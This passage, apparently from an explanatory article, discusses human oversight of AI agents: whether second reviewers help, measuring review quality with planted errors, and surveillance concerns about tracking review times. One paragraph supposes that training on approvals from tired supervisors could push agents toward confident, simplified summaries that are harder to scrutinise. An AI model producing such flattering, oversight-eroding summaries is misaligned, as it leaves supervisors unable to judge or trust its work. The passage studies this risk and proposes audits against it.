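Adding a second reviewer may not make supervision much safer, since a second person did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment. An independent reviewer has less reason to approve bad work, but may know less about the task and feel less involved in it, as the 747 pilots seemed to when a colleague was flying.

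Mitchell and colleagues also suggest measuring how well supervision works. A company could check whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, whether people disagree with the agent less often over time, and whether they ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. Like a rising approval rate, shorter reviews and fewer disagreements could also mean that the agent has improved. Planted errors are a clearer test because the company knows the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues propose treating a missed planted error as a sign that the supervisor needs a break, a different task or more training.

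Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired supervisors approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour confident, simplified summaries that make the next supervisor's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues raise this possibility and recommend auditing approvals against an independent measure of quality before anyone treats them as evidence of good work.

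Tracking how long people spend on reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could reuse the data to judge staff. People also adapt to a measure once it has consequences for them. A developer who knows that the company tracks review times can leave each prompt open for ten seconds while reading something else.
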